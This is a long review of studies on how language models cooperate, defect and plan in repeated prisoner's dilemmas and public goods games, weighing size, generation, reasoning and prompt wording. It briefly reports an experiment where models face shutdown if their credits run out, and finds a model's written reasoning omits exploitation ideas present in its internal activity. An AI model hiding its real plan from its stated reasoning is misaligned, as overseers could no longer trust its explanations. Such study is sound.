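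| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% |

The most cooperative models are not especially forgiving. Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated after its partner cooperated, and almost never after its partner defected. Only five of the 25 models (GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek R1, Ministral 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) cooperated after more than 10% of defections. GPT-4's reluctance to cooperate after a defection is therefore common among its successors.

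Affonso sorts the models into types, including "strict reciprocators", said to play something like tit-for-tat, and "grudge-holders", said to play something like grim trigger. A forgiveness rate of 3% separates the two. Gemini 3 Pro, a grudge-holder, cooperated after about five of 181 defections, and Claude Opus 4.5, a strict reciprocator, after about seven of 172. That difference is far too small to show that the two models follow different strategies. Affonso also lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although it meets the definition of a grudge-holder.

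Llama 3.3 70B stands out because it cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. Affonso wonders whether this reflects contrarian reasoning or a side effect of training. The pattern could also come from pooling ten different games. If Llama cooperated most in the games where its partners defected most, it would appear to reward defection even if it ignored its partners' moves.

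### Friendlier partners for the frontier models

How often a reciprocating model cooperates depends heavily on its partner. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player cooperates 100% of the time with a partner that always cooperates and 10% of the time with one that always defects. So part of the gap between Haiku and the larger Claude models could come from differences in their opponents.

From the second round onwards, Opus 4.6 cooperated 68% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%, a gap of about 31 percentage points. If each model kept its own reciprocation and forgiveness rates but both had partners that cooperated as often as Haiku's did, the gap would fall to 12 points. With partners that cooperated as often as Opus's, it would fall to 17 points. The difference in partners is therefore associated with roughly half of the original gap, or somewhat more.

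This adjustment may go too far, because partners such as tit-for-tat cooperate more when the player does, so their cooperation is partly the player's doing. But the larger Claude models show no sign of a size effect among themselves, since Opus, the more expensive line, cooperated only about one percentage point more than Sonnet in each generation. The only large jump in Anthropic's results is between Haiku and Sonnet, which is also where the opponents change. Haiku played the scripts too, so comparing the models on those games alone would be much fairer, but the published averages combine them with Haiku's games against other models.

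Differences in their partners can't explain the gap in cooperation between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 10.5% of the time even when its partner had just cooperated, so friendlier partners would not have raised its cooperation rate much. But GPT-5.4 is also a later version than GPT-5 Mini, and GPT-5.3, which was also in the frontier group, cooperated only 23.0% of the time. The gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 is about as large as many of the gaps attributed to size.

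The GPT-4.1 family is a better test because all three models share a version number. Cooperation fell from 53.7% for the full model to 38.5% for Mini and 15.1% for Nano. The full model faced only scripted opponents, but Mini and Nano were in the same group. Mini reciprocated almost twice as often as Nano. GPT-5 Mini also cooperated more than GPT-5 Nano, though both rates are close to zero. These OpenAI results are the best support in the study for the idea that larger models cooperate more.

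Google's results don't fit that pattern, since Gemini 3 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro cooperated almost equally often. The few cheaper models with published sizes don't fit it either. Ministral, with 14 billion parameters, cooperated more than Llama, with 70 billion, or DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion. These three models come from different developers, so comparing them can't rule out a size effect within one family, but it shows that parameter count alone is a poor predictor of cooperation.

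### Changes between generations

Affonso reports that cooperation declined across five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o Mini through GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 Nano. Two of the four steps are from a Mini to a cheaper Nano of the same generation, so the series mixes changes in generation with changes in size. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, so most of the decline remains when the Nano models are excluded.

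The "33-fold" fall in cooperation is between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Defection only doubled, from 49.7% to 98.5%. GPT-5 Mini defected 93.7% of the time, less than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, yet Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". The change could still matter a lot to the company, because a model that defects half the time is very different from one that nearly always does.

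OpenAI also sells the GPT-5 models as reasoning models, unlike GPT-4o Mini and the GPT-4.1 models, although Affonso lists none of OpenAI's models as "thinking". The sharp drop between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini therefore coincides with a change in reasoning as well as a new generation. The drop could be another case of the pattern Li and Shirado found when they compared GPT-4o with o1.

But reasoning made almost no difference to the two models that Affonso tested with thinking both on and off. Turning it on lowered Haiku's cooperation rate from 39.8% to 39.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than V3. These comparisons are a limited test of reasoning because the ordinary models could also write out their reasons before choosing, and Affonso collected more than half a million of these explanations. The comparison is largely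 between two amounts of reasoning, whereas Li and Shirado compared answers with reasoning to answers without it.

Google's Flash models offer a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's models because they all belong to one product line and were in the same test group. Their cooperation rate rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then to 56.8% over three generations. The rise did not continue in the newest Google model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cooperated 35.7% of the time. That is about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, and the margins of error don't overlap.

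Both developers' models presumably became more capable over these generations, but one developer's models became more cooperative and the other's became less so. This is good evidence against a general rule that progress makes models either more or less cooperative. It fits the idea that training decisions matter, but the developers haven't disclosed what they changed, so we can't tell which decisions mattered.

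### Two Llama models of the same size

Comparing models with the same parameter count avoids part of this problem. In *Nicer Than Humans*, released in 2024 and published in 2025, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, along with GPT-3.5. The models played 100-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their prompt included the number of rounds, an instruction to score as many points as possible in the long run, and a record of the last ten rounds.

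The models' partners cooperated at random, regardless of what the models did, so always defecting was the best strategy. If the partner cooperates with probability α, defecting earns an average of 5α + (1 − α) points a round and cooperating earns 3α. Against a partner that cooperates 80% of the time, defecting earns 4.2 points and cooperating earns 2.4.

Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated with a partner that cooperated 40% of the time or less. Its cooperation rose steeply when the partner cooperated 60 to 70% of the time, and above that level it tended to forgive occasional defections. Llama 3 was much stricter, cooperating less than 30% of the time with every partner that sometimes defected but nearly 100% of the time with one that never did.

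In a statistical comparison with textbook strategies, Llama 3's play was closest to grim trigger at every level of partner cooperation. Llama 2's play shifted from grim trigger to always cooperating as the partner became more cooperative. Grim trigger would produce very little cooperation even with a fairly friendly partner. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time, a grim-trigger player cooperates in only about ten of the 100 rounds on average, because the partner's first defection tends to come early.

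The results suggest that Llama 3 was more unforgiving than greedy, although Fontana and the other researchers call it exploitative. With a partner that always cooperated, it could have earned 5 points a round by defecting, but it mostly cooperated and earned 3. GPT-4 did the same with its fully cooperative partners. Because the prompt asked for as many points as possible, Llama 3's refusal to forgive a partner that couldn't respond was also the better strategy.

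The two Llamas have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them. The contrast between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in Akata and colleagues' experiment also suggests that size isn't the explanation, though OpenAI never confirmed that those two models were the same size. But Llama 3 was also newer and generally more capable, and Meta changed both its data and its training. The result therefore fits the view that more capable models cooperate less just as well as the view that training matters more than size. To distinguish between these views, researchers would need to compare versions of one base model given different kinds of further training.

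Llama 2's behaviour also depended on how much of the game it could see. Against a partner that always defected, it soon learned to defect, and it kept defecting if it could see only the last ten rounds. When it could see the whole game, it started cooperating again and cooperated in every round after round 50. Llama 3 kept defecting in both cases. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 has a preference for cooperation and struggles to use long prompts. To avoid this problem, they showed models only the last ten rounds in the main experiment. Llama 2's return to cooperation shows that a model's difficulty with a prompt can easily be mistaken for forgiveness.

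### Whether a style of play carries over

If training gives a model a lasting cooperative or selfish character, the model should behave similarly in different experiments, but several models don't. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated almost every time in Li and Shirado's one-shot games, but in only 8.3% of Affonso's rounds. With Li and Shirado's results as the starting point, Google's models would seem to have become less cooperative over the generations, not more.

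Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than any other model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, but in Affonso's study it had the fifth-lowest cooperation rate of 25 models. The two games differed in their rules and in how the models could respond to one another, and some of those differences evidently had a large effect on Llama's behavior.

Alibaba's Qwen models also behaved differently across studies. A Qwen 2.5 model always cooperated in Gao and Raffo's experiment, whereas *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that Qwen stayed close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Llama played more like people in that study. Knowing that Alibaba developed a model therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will cooperate.

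Studies agree more that models from different developers play differently within the same experiment. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven tournaments run by researchers at King's College London and Oxford. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models made more than 30,000 choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and showed clear differences. They were given the probability that the game would end, rather than a fixed number of rounds as Affonso's models were.

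More recent work also casts doubt on the idea that models have a stable character. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had frontier models choose between packages of tasks that earned credits for themselves and another model. Each model had to spend credits on its own upkeep and would be shut down if it ran out. The researchers concluded that current models don't have "very sticky behavioral dispositions" in this area, because changes to the framing or to the model's suggested role could alter its behaviour dramatically.

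Perrault and Wilder add that models can cooperate equally often for different reasons. One model may value its partner's success, while another may help only because it expects something in return. Researchers can test for the second motive by varying whether the partner will find out what the model chose. If a model helps less when its partner will never know, its cooperation was probably at least partly strategic. Researchers can't use Affonso's reciprocation rates to tell these motives apart, because the partner saw every move.

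### The newest models

Nobody seems to have published results from a repeated prisoner's dilemma for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested the teamwork of one Gemini 4 model, Argon. Argon passed all six runs of a task in which it had to ask a colleague for an unshared report of flooding at a landing site. The task required pooling information, so it doesn't show how Argon would treat a partner it could exploit.

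The closest result for Opus 5.5 comes from *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight recent models in two repeated resource games. Teams of five copies of the same model collected apples on maps with partly hidden rules, and had five attempts at each map. In one game, apples grew only if a player spent time cleaning a river. In the other, picked apples grew back only while other apples remained nearby.

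Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. However, every team, including the Opus team, eventually exhausted the orchard in the second game, even though the strongest model had written in its notes about the conflict between individual and shared interests. In the river game, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. Guo and colleagues also mixed five different models and found that one cooperative agent could keep the apples growing in the river game, though this left it worse off, but could not save the orchard. This makes sense because one agent can clean a river alone but can't stop four others from picking apples.

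These results don't show that Opus 5.5 is more cooperative than its rivals. Its score also reflects how quickly it worked out the hidden rules, and each model played only three maps per game. The agents also couldn't talk to one another, and the same restriction made successful models overuse the resource in Piatti and colleagues' fishing simulation.

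## Whether larger models plan over the length of a game

A player that plans ahead chooses each move partly for its effect on later rounds. How often the player cooperates depends on its partner and on when the game ends. The table shows what a player earns with each of three simple plans over ten rounds, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, when it knows which round is last.

| Partner | Cooperate throughout | Cooperate nine times, then defect | Defect throughout |
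|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 80 | 82 | 55 |
| Always cooperates | 80 | 82 | 100 |
| Always defects | 0 | 5 | 50 |

In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Against the other two partners, the best plan is to defect in every round. A model that plans well can therefore cooperate in 90% of rounds or in none, depending on its partner.

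When the end of a game is uncertain, the best strategy depends on how likely the game is to continue. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns far more than constant defection if the probability of another round is 0.9. If the probability is 0.25, constant defection earns slightly more, at 11.7 points against 10.7. A model that plans ahead should therefore always cooperate in the first game and always defect in the second, even though its partner and its goal are the same in both.

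A cooperation rate alone can't show whether larger models plan better. A better test is whether a model plays differently when the chance of another round changes, when a known last round arrives, or when it meets a different kind of partner. The last round gets the most attention but has little effect on the score. Against tit-for-tat, defecting only in the tenth and last round gains two points over steady cooperation, while defecting in every round loses 25.

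### One model family at six sizes

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, compares how models of published sizes from one family play a repeated dilemma. Most of this research lacks such a comparison. The models are Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Four copies of a model played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended the round with 32 tokens instead of 20, but a player lost 0.6 tokens on each one it contributed. The prompt stated the number of rounds and asked for only an amount, so the models had little room to reason in writing.

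Teo varied the model's size, its temperature, the numerical precision of its parameters and the wording of the prompt. Half of the runs used base models, and half used instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in following requests. This made 360 combinations, each with 24 groups of players. The table gives the estimated effects of size and tuning. Teo codes tuning the other way round, so the signs for tuning here are the reverse of the published ones.

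| Outcome | Larger size | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in round one | −0.010 (not significant) | +0.120 |
| Average contribution in rounds six to ten | −0.031 | +0.080 |
| Proportional decline during the game | +0.054 | +0.211 |

These coefficients imply that going from the smallest model to the largest, which has 64 times as many parameters, lowers contributions in the second half of the game by roughly 1.9 tokens out of 20. Instruction tuning raises them by roughly 3.2 tokens. Within this family, larger models cooperated a little less, but instruction tuning mattered more than size.

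A single coefficient also doesn't show how unevenly contributions changed with model size. With neutral wording, the tuned models' average contributions in the final round, from smallest to largest, were 9.8, 13.0, 11.5, 15.6, 12.5 and 8.0 tokens. Testing only the 0.5B and 7B models would therefore suggest that larger models cooperate more, while testing only the 7B and 32B models would suggest that they cooperate less.

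In the human experiment that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, so the "decline" in the table mostly means a slower rise. The human decline doesn't prove foresight, because people also give less when others disappoint them. But the models gave more as the known end of the game approached, so they were not preparing for it.

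Teo then tested planning more directly on fewer model sizes, telling some models that the game would last ten rounds and others that it would continue after each round with probability 0.8. A probability of 0.8 is high enough for selfish players to sustain full contributions. The threshold is (44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 0.5, because a player who stops contributing gets 44 tokens once and 20 a round after that, instead of 32 every round. In the ten-round game, backward induction predicts no contributions.

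Only the tuned 32B model contributed more when the game's end was uncertain, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens depending on the temperature. The smaller models and all the base models played both versions alike. A longer game doesn't explain the 32B model's increase, because the uncertain version lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed one.

This is the draft's best evidence that size helps a model plan, but it comes from one model and one continuation probability. The model may have learned that people cooperate in games with no fixed end, without calculating the value of another round. Teo favours that explanation because the 32B model contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one when the prompt announced the final round. Teo treats the exception as noise.

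However, the draft's example of this prompt contains the final-round announcement after only two rounds of a supposedly ten-round game. If the experiment used the same text, the model received two conflicting statements, so its failure to react is weaker evidence about backward induction.

Larger models did respond more to the other players. When the prompt stated what the other three would give, the 1.5B model raised its own contribution by 0.12 to 0.23 tokens for each extra token from the others. The 7B model raised its by 0.25 to 0.34 tokens and the 32B model by 0.47 to 0.70, which is close to the figure for people who match what others give. Teo interprets this as deeper strategic reasoning. But a player loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, whatever the others do, so matching them is reciprocity. It raises a player's own earnings only if it influences what the others do later.

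A version of the game with punishment also hints at a size effect. Players could pay one token to take three from another player, which benefits the punisher only if it changes later behaviour. The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models tended to punish the players who had contributed most, while the 32B model tended to punish those who had contributed least. Only the 32B model's targeting could support cooperation, although the option to punish didn't raise contributions at any size. Teo treats these results as secondary, partly because the program recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment.

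### Cooperating or defecting in the last round

Some frontier models in Affonso's study reacted strongly to a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round one, stayed above 54% through round nine and then fell to 0% in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to 0%. Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 82 points.

Anthropic's models still cooperated more than half the time in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly every time in round one and 56.9% of the time in round ten. In the last round, Opus 4.5 cooperated 56.3% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 58.9% of the time. All three rates are far above the 14 to 22% typical of people playing a ten-round game for the first time.

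Gemini's last-round defection requires only recognizing that no rounds remain, not full backward induction. A player that also expected its partner to defect in round ten would defect in round nine, but Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in that round. That was sensible against a script such as tit-for-tat, which plays the same way however many rounds remain. A better test would be to tell the model that its partner will defect in round ten and see whether the model then defects from round nine.

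Affonso thinks the Gemini models build up trust in order to exploit it at the end of the game. The models' written explanations give this some support, because they shift from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. But a model that had only learned to defect in last rounds might use the same words.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may pursue cooperation for its own sake, because they still mention fairness and mutual benefit in the final round. But Affonso acknowledges that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to these choices.

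The 57% figure averages over different games and scripted partners, some of which defect. Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection, so much of its fall from nearly 100% was probably retaliation. It may have cooperated in almost every final round with partners that had cooperated throughout, as GPT-4 did with its friendly partners.

The Claude models can probably recognise the benefit of defecting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, where the prompt told it to maximise its points, and the last round of a repeated game offers the same choice, except that the players have already played earlier rounds. The sample prompt in Affonso's paper doesn't set a goal, so giving up two points to treat a partner fairly isn't a mistake by any standard the model was given.

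A Claude model that cooperates in the final round might still be doing so because it values fairness, because it is repaying the partner's earlier cooperation, or because it doesn't think about the end of the game unless prompted. Researchers could ask the model, just before its final move, whether the partner can still respond and which option pays more. If it answered both questions correctly and still cooperated, failure to consider the end would be a poor explanation. They could also have the partner defect just before the last round to see whether the model's cooperation depends on being treated well.

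Teo suggests that Affonso's models defect in the last round because they are larger than 32 billion parameters, so backward induction may appear only above that size. The Claude results make this doubtful as a general rule, since the frontier Claude models are presumably also that large. Affonso groups the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3 Pro, so the clearest split in last-round behaviour is between developers rather than price tiers.

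Defecting in the last round isn't by itself a sign of planning. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, so its last round looks almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. The two models' play differed clearly only in the first nine rounds.

### When the chance of another round changes

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied how long the models could expect a game to last. The Decoder's article on strategic fingerprints covers this study. In the main tournaments, two Google agents and two OpenAI agents played against each other and against two copies of each of ten scripted strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each of the first four phases, better-scoring types gained copies and worse-scoring types lost them.

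The prompt gave the chance of the game ending after each round and told the model to maximise its total score and give a reason before each move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can be sustained only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Cooperation could therefore raise the model's total score when the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, but not when it was 75%. The first two rows below give the expected totals against tit-for-tat, ignoring a limit of 30 rounds that few games reached. The other rows give the models' cooperation rates.

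| | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from always cooperating | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Points from always defecting | 14 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated most of the time in longer games and almost never in very short ones, much as a planner should. GPT-4o mini did the opposite in the shortest games. Both were recent, inexpensive models at the time, so neither generation nor price explains the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been helped by its ability to reason at length before answering, which GPT-4o mini lacks.

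The newer models cooperated more than the older ones from the same developer in both longer games. Better planning could explain this, but the older models didn't play in the 75% condition, where a planner should stop cooperating, so we can't tell whether they would have adapted to it. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once, and GPT-4o mini made just 194 decisions in the 75% tournament before selection eliminated it.

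Gemini 2.5 Flash did less well against grim trigger, cooperating in only 70% of its moves in the games with a 10% chance of ending. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have started the breakdowns. In a game expected to last about ten rounds, an early defection loses far more than it gains. A model can evidently respond well to a stated probability and still misjudge what a particular partner will do.

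Payne and Alloui-Cros also examined a sample of the models' written reasons. The Gemini models mentioned the length of the game in about 95% of them and the OpenAI models in about 76%. In the 75% condition, one of GPT-4o mini's explanations mentioned the high chance of the game ending but still recommended cooperating, to build trust in case there were more rounds.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that thinking about the game's length helped determine the models' moves. In games with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of sampled moves when it mentioned the length and 81.6% when it didn't. But these figures seem to combine Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, which cooperated at different rates. If the older model mentioned the length more often, the same gap would appear even if thinking about length had no effect on either model's moves.

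They also think that varying the chance of ending makes memorised answers less useful. This rules out a model that always gives the same answer, but not one that has learned to cooperate in long games and defect in short ones. Continuation probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 would be a harder test with these payoffs, because a model couldn't tell them apart with only a rough sense of "long" and "short".

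### People and models with matching game lengths

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models with the people in a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. Some games ended at random, with a continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Others lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the random games. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so the threshold continuation probability for sustaining cooperation is about 0.54.

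| Average rounds | People, random ending | Models, random ending | People, fixed ending | Models, fixed ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 33.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 38.4% | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 37.8% | 21.4% | 24.0% |

In the longer games, both people and models cooperated more when the ending was random, but probably for different reasons. A continuation probability of zero and a fixed length of one describe the same one-round game, and people treated them alike. The models cooperated 17 percentage points more in that game when the prompt described the ending as random, about as large a gap as in the two-round games. Much of their apparent response to an uncertain future was therefore a response to how the prompt was worded.

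Nearly all of the gap in the one-round games came from two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100% of the time when the prompt gave a zero chance of continuing and 37.5% when it specified one round. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the rates were 62.5% and 25%. Each rate appears to come from only 32 decisions, so it is imprecise, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

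The result is also a reason for caution about Teo's 32B model, which contributed more when told that the game had no fixed end. Without a version that used the same language but had no chance of another round, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the wording.

People cooperated more when the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, which crosses the threshold. The models' average cooperation rate stayed at about 38%. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated more at the higher probability, by less than one percentage point. GPT-4o's rate fell from 48.4% to 36.6%.

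The two dedicated reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, nearly always defected regardless of how the game ended, with cooperation rates that never exceeded 9.0% and 1.6% respectively. This isn't necessarily an error, since defection can be an equilibrium even above the threshold, but it shows no sensitivity to the future. In these games, reasoning training moved the models closer to the one-shot answer but didn't teach them to recognize when repetition might change that answer.

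### A last round that the players didn't know about

Judging whether a model plans ahead requires knowing what the players know about when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier paper, partly because they had got this wrong. Seven models had played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which they could exchange messages before choosing. In the earlier paper, the researchers described the games as having a random length with a maximum that the players knew, and compared the models' cooperation with the constant defection that backward induction predicts.

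Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison because the models did not know which round was last and so could not reason backward from it. In rounds 11 to 15, the models cooperated in 89.5% of their valid moves. That would look irrational if they knew the game was ending, but it can be sensible if they expected it to continue. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is rational for two grim-trigger players if they believe there is at least a 50% chance of another round.

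A second error made some models seem less cooperative than they were. The researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2, a reasoning model, often reached the limit before answering. The program recorded each empty answer as a defection, which affected 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. Counting these false defections, cooperation appeared to fall to 76%. Among valid moves, it fell only from 94.5% in the first two rounds to 89.5% in the last five.

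The first error made ordinary cooperation look like a failure to plan. The second could have made missing answers look like strategic defection, especially in comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary ones, because models that write long chains of thought are more likely to run out of space before answering.

### Keeping track of the opponent

Planning also requires some idea of how the partner will respond. Zheng and colleagues tested this in rock-paper-scissors with two computer opponents. After a win or loss, each opponent followed a simple rule 80% of the time. One repeated its move after a win and switched to the move that beats its previous one after a loss. The other repeated its move after a loss and switched to the move that its previous one beats after a win. A player who noticed either pattern could predict most of the opponent's moves.

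Over 50 rounds, people won 2.0 more rounds than they lost against the first program and 6.4 more against the second. The models did better than people against the first program, winning by 4.5 rounds, but lost to the second by 6.4. R1 lost to the second program by an average of 20.3 rounds, the worst result of any model, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it by 0.7. Reasoning training therefore gave no consistent advantage, although each average covers only three matches.

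It is less clear how well models adapt when an opponent changes strategy during a game. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) replaced one scripted strategy with another partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their results table, the best model adapted in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but they write in the introduction that the model adapted more slowly.

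The paper also concludes that people cooperated more after the switch, but its table gives 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model. The study had only ten human participants, and its main text doesn't name the model. It shows that a language model can change its play after an opponent does, but it is poor evidence on whether models or people adapt faster, and it doesn't compare model sizes.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. The model played 50 games against each of five scripted partners, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers cut its chain of thought after each sentence and measured its current guess at which partner it was facing and the move it was most likely to make.

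The table shows how the model's answers changed between the start and end of its reasoning.

| Partner | Correct identification, before and after | Probability of the best move, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

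Reasoning seems to help with every partner except tit-for-tat, but most of that improvement could come from a general shift towards defection. Defecting is the best move against the first three partners, and also against grim trigger once it has started to retaliate. Only tit-for-tat always calls for cooperation, and the model's chance of defecting against it rose from 29% to 65% with reasoning. The model did identify unconditional cooperators much better after reasoning, but this mostly helped it exploit them.

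In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model misidentified tit-for-tat at the end of its reasoning, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier and then abandoned the idea. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the model expressed less confusion as a game went on, whether or not its belief was right, and rarely recovered from a wrong one.

Some of these mistakes were hard to avoid by observation alone. The model could see only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat player looks exactly like one that always defects. But the model could have tested its partner by cooperating for two rounds. Given the prompt's 70% chance of another round, restoring cooperation with tit-for-tat gains about 3.7 points over continuing to defect, while two wasted attempts against a constant defector lose 1.7. The test is worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is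 above about one in three. Instead, the model's defection rate rose from 55% in the first ten rounds of these games to 73% in the last ten.

The stated 70% continuation probability was also misleading, because every game lasted 30 rounds. At that probability, a game would reach round 30 about once in 31,000 attempts. The longer games make the model's choices harder to justify, since more future rounds make restoring cooperation even more valuable.

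The model's internal activity seemed to include considerations that were missing from its written reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activity inclines it to write, even if it never writes them. Words about punishment appeared more often in these estimates against random, tit-for-tat and grim-trigger partners than against the two partners that always made the same move. In one round against tit-for-tat, words about exploitation appeared in the estimates 605 tokens before the model wrote any. This is a reason not to treat a model's explanation as a full record of its plan, though it doesn't prove that those ideas caused the defection in that round.

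## How payoffs, wording and instructions change the comparison

A gap in cooperation between a small model and a large one is evidence about size only if it persists when the experiment changes in ways unrelated to size. Some changes, such as paying in cents instead of dollars or listing the two options in the opposite order, leave the game the same and give a player no reason to choose differently. Telling a player that its partner is a friend might give it a reason, but this can still distort a comparison if some models respond to the story more than others.

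The gaps in cooperation that researchers have linked to model size are mostly moderate. In Teo's experiment, going from the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to the largest lowered late contributions by just under 10% of the endowment. In Affonso's games, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 23 percentage points more than GPT-4.1 Nano, and all 25 models fell within a range of 70 points. Changes to payoffs, wording and instructions have changed a single model's cooperation by as much or more.

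### The same dilemma in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the units. With payoffs of 1,000, 800, 500 and 0 instead of 10, 8, 5 and 0, defecting still earns more whatever the partner does. The continuation probability at which cooperation becomes sustainable also stays the same, because the multiplier λ cancels:

(λT − λR) / (λT − λP) = (T − R) / (T − P) = 0.4.

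Theory therefore predicts no change in behaviour if the player cares only about the payoffs. But a player that also counted betraying a partner as a fixed loss of 5 points would not betray a cooperator to gain 2 points, though it might to gain 200.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested the prediction on five commercial models. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself, framed as a criminal interrogation. The payoffs were penalties: 0 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 10,000 games in five languages.

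| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. It had both the lowest and the highest cooperation rates of the five models, so it ranked last at some payoff scales and first at others. The order of the other four varied less, with Gemini cooperating more than Claude, GPT and Qwen at every scale.

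The models' cooperation rates also changed in different directions as the payoffs grew. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more and then levelled off, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less. Claude's rate dipped at payoffs somewhat below the original ones and then recovered. Averaging the five models hides much of this variation, because the average changed by only 15 points, less than the individual rates for Gemini, GPT or Grok.

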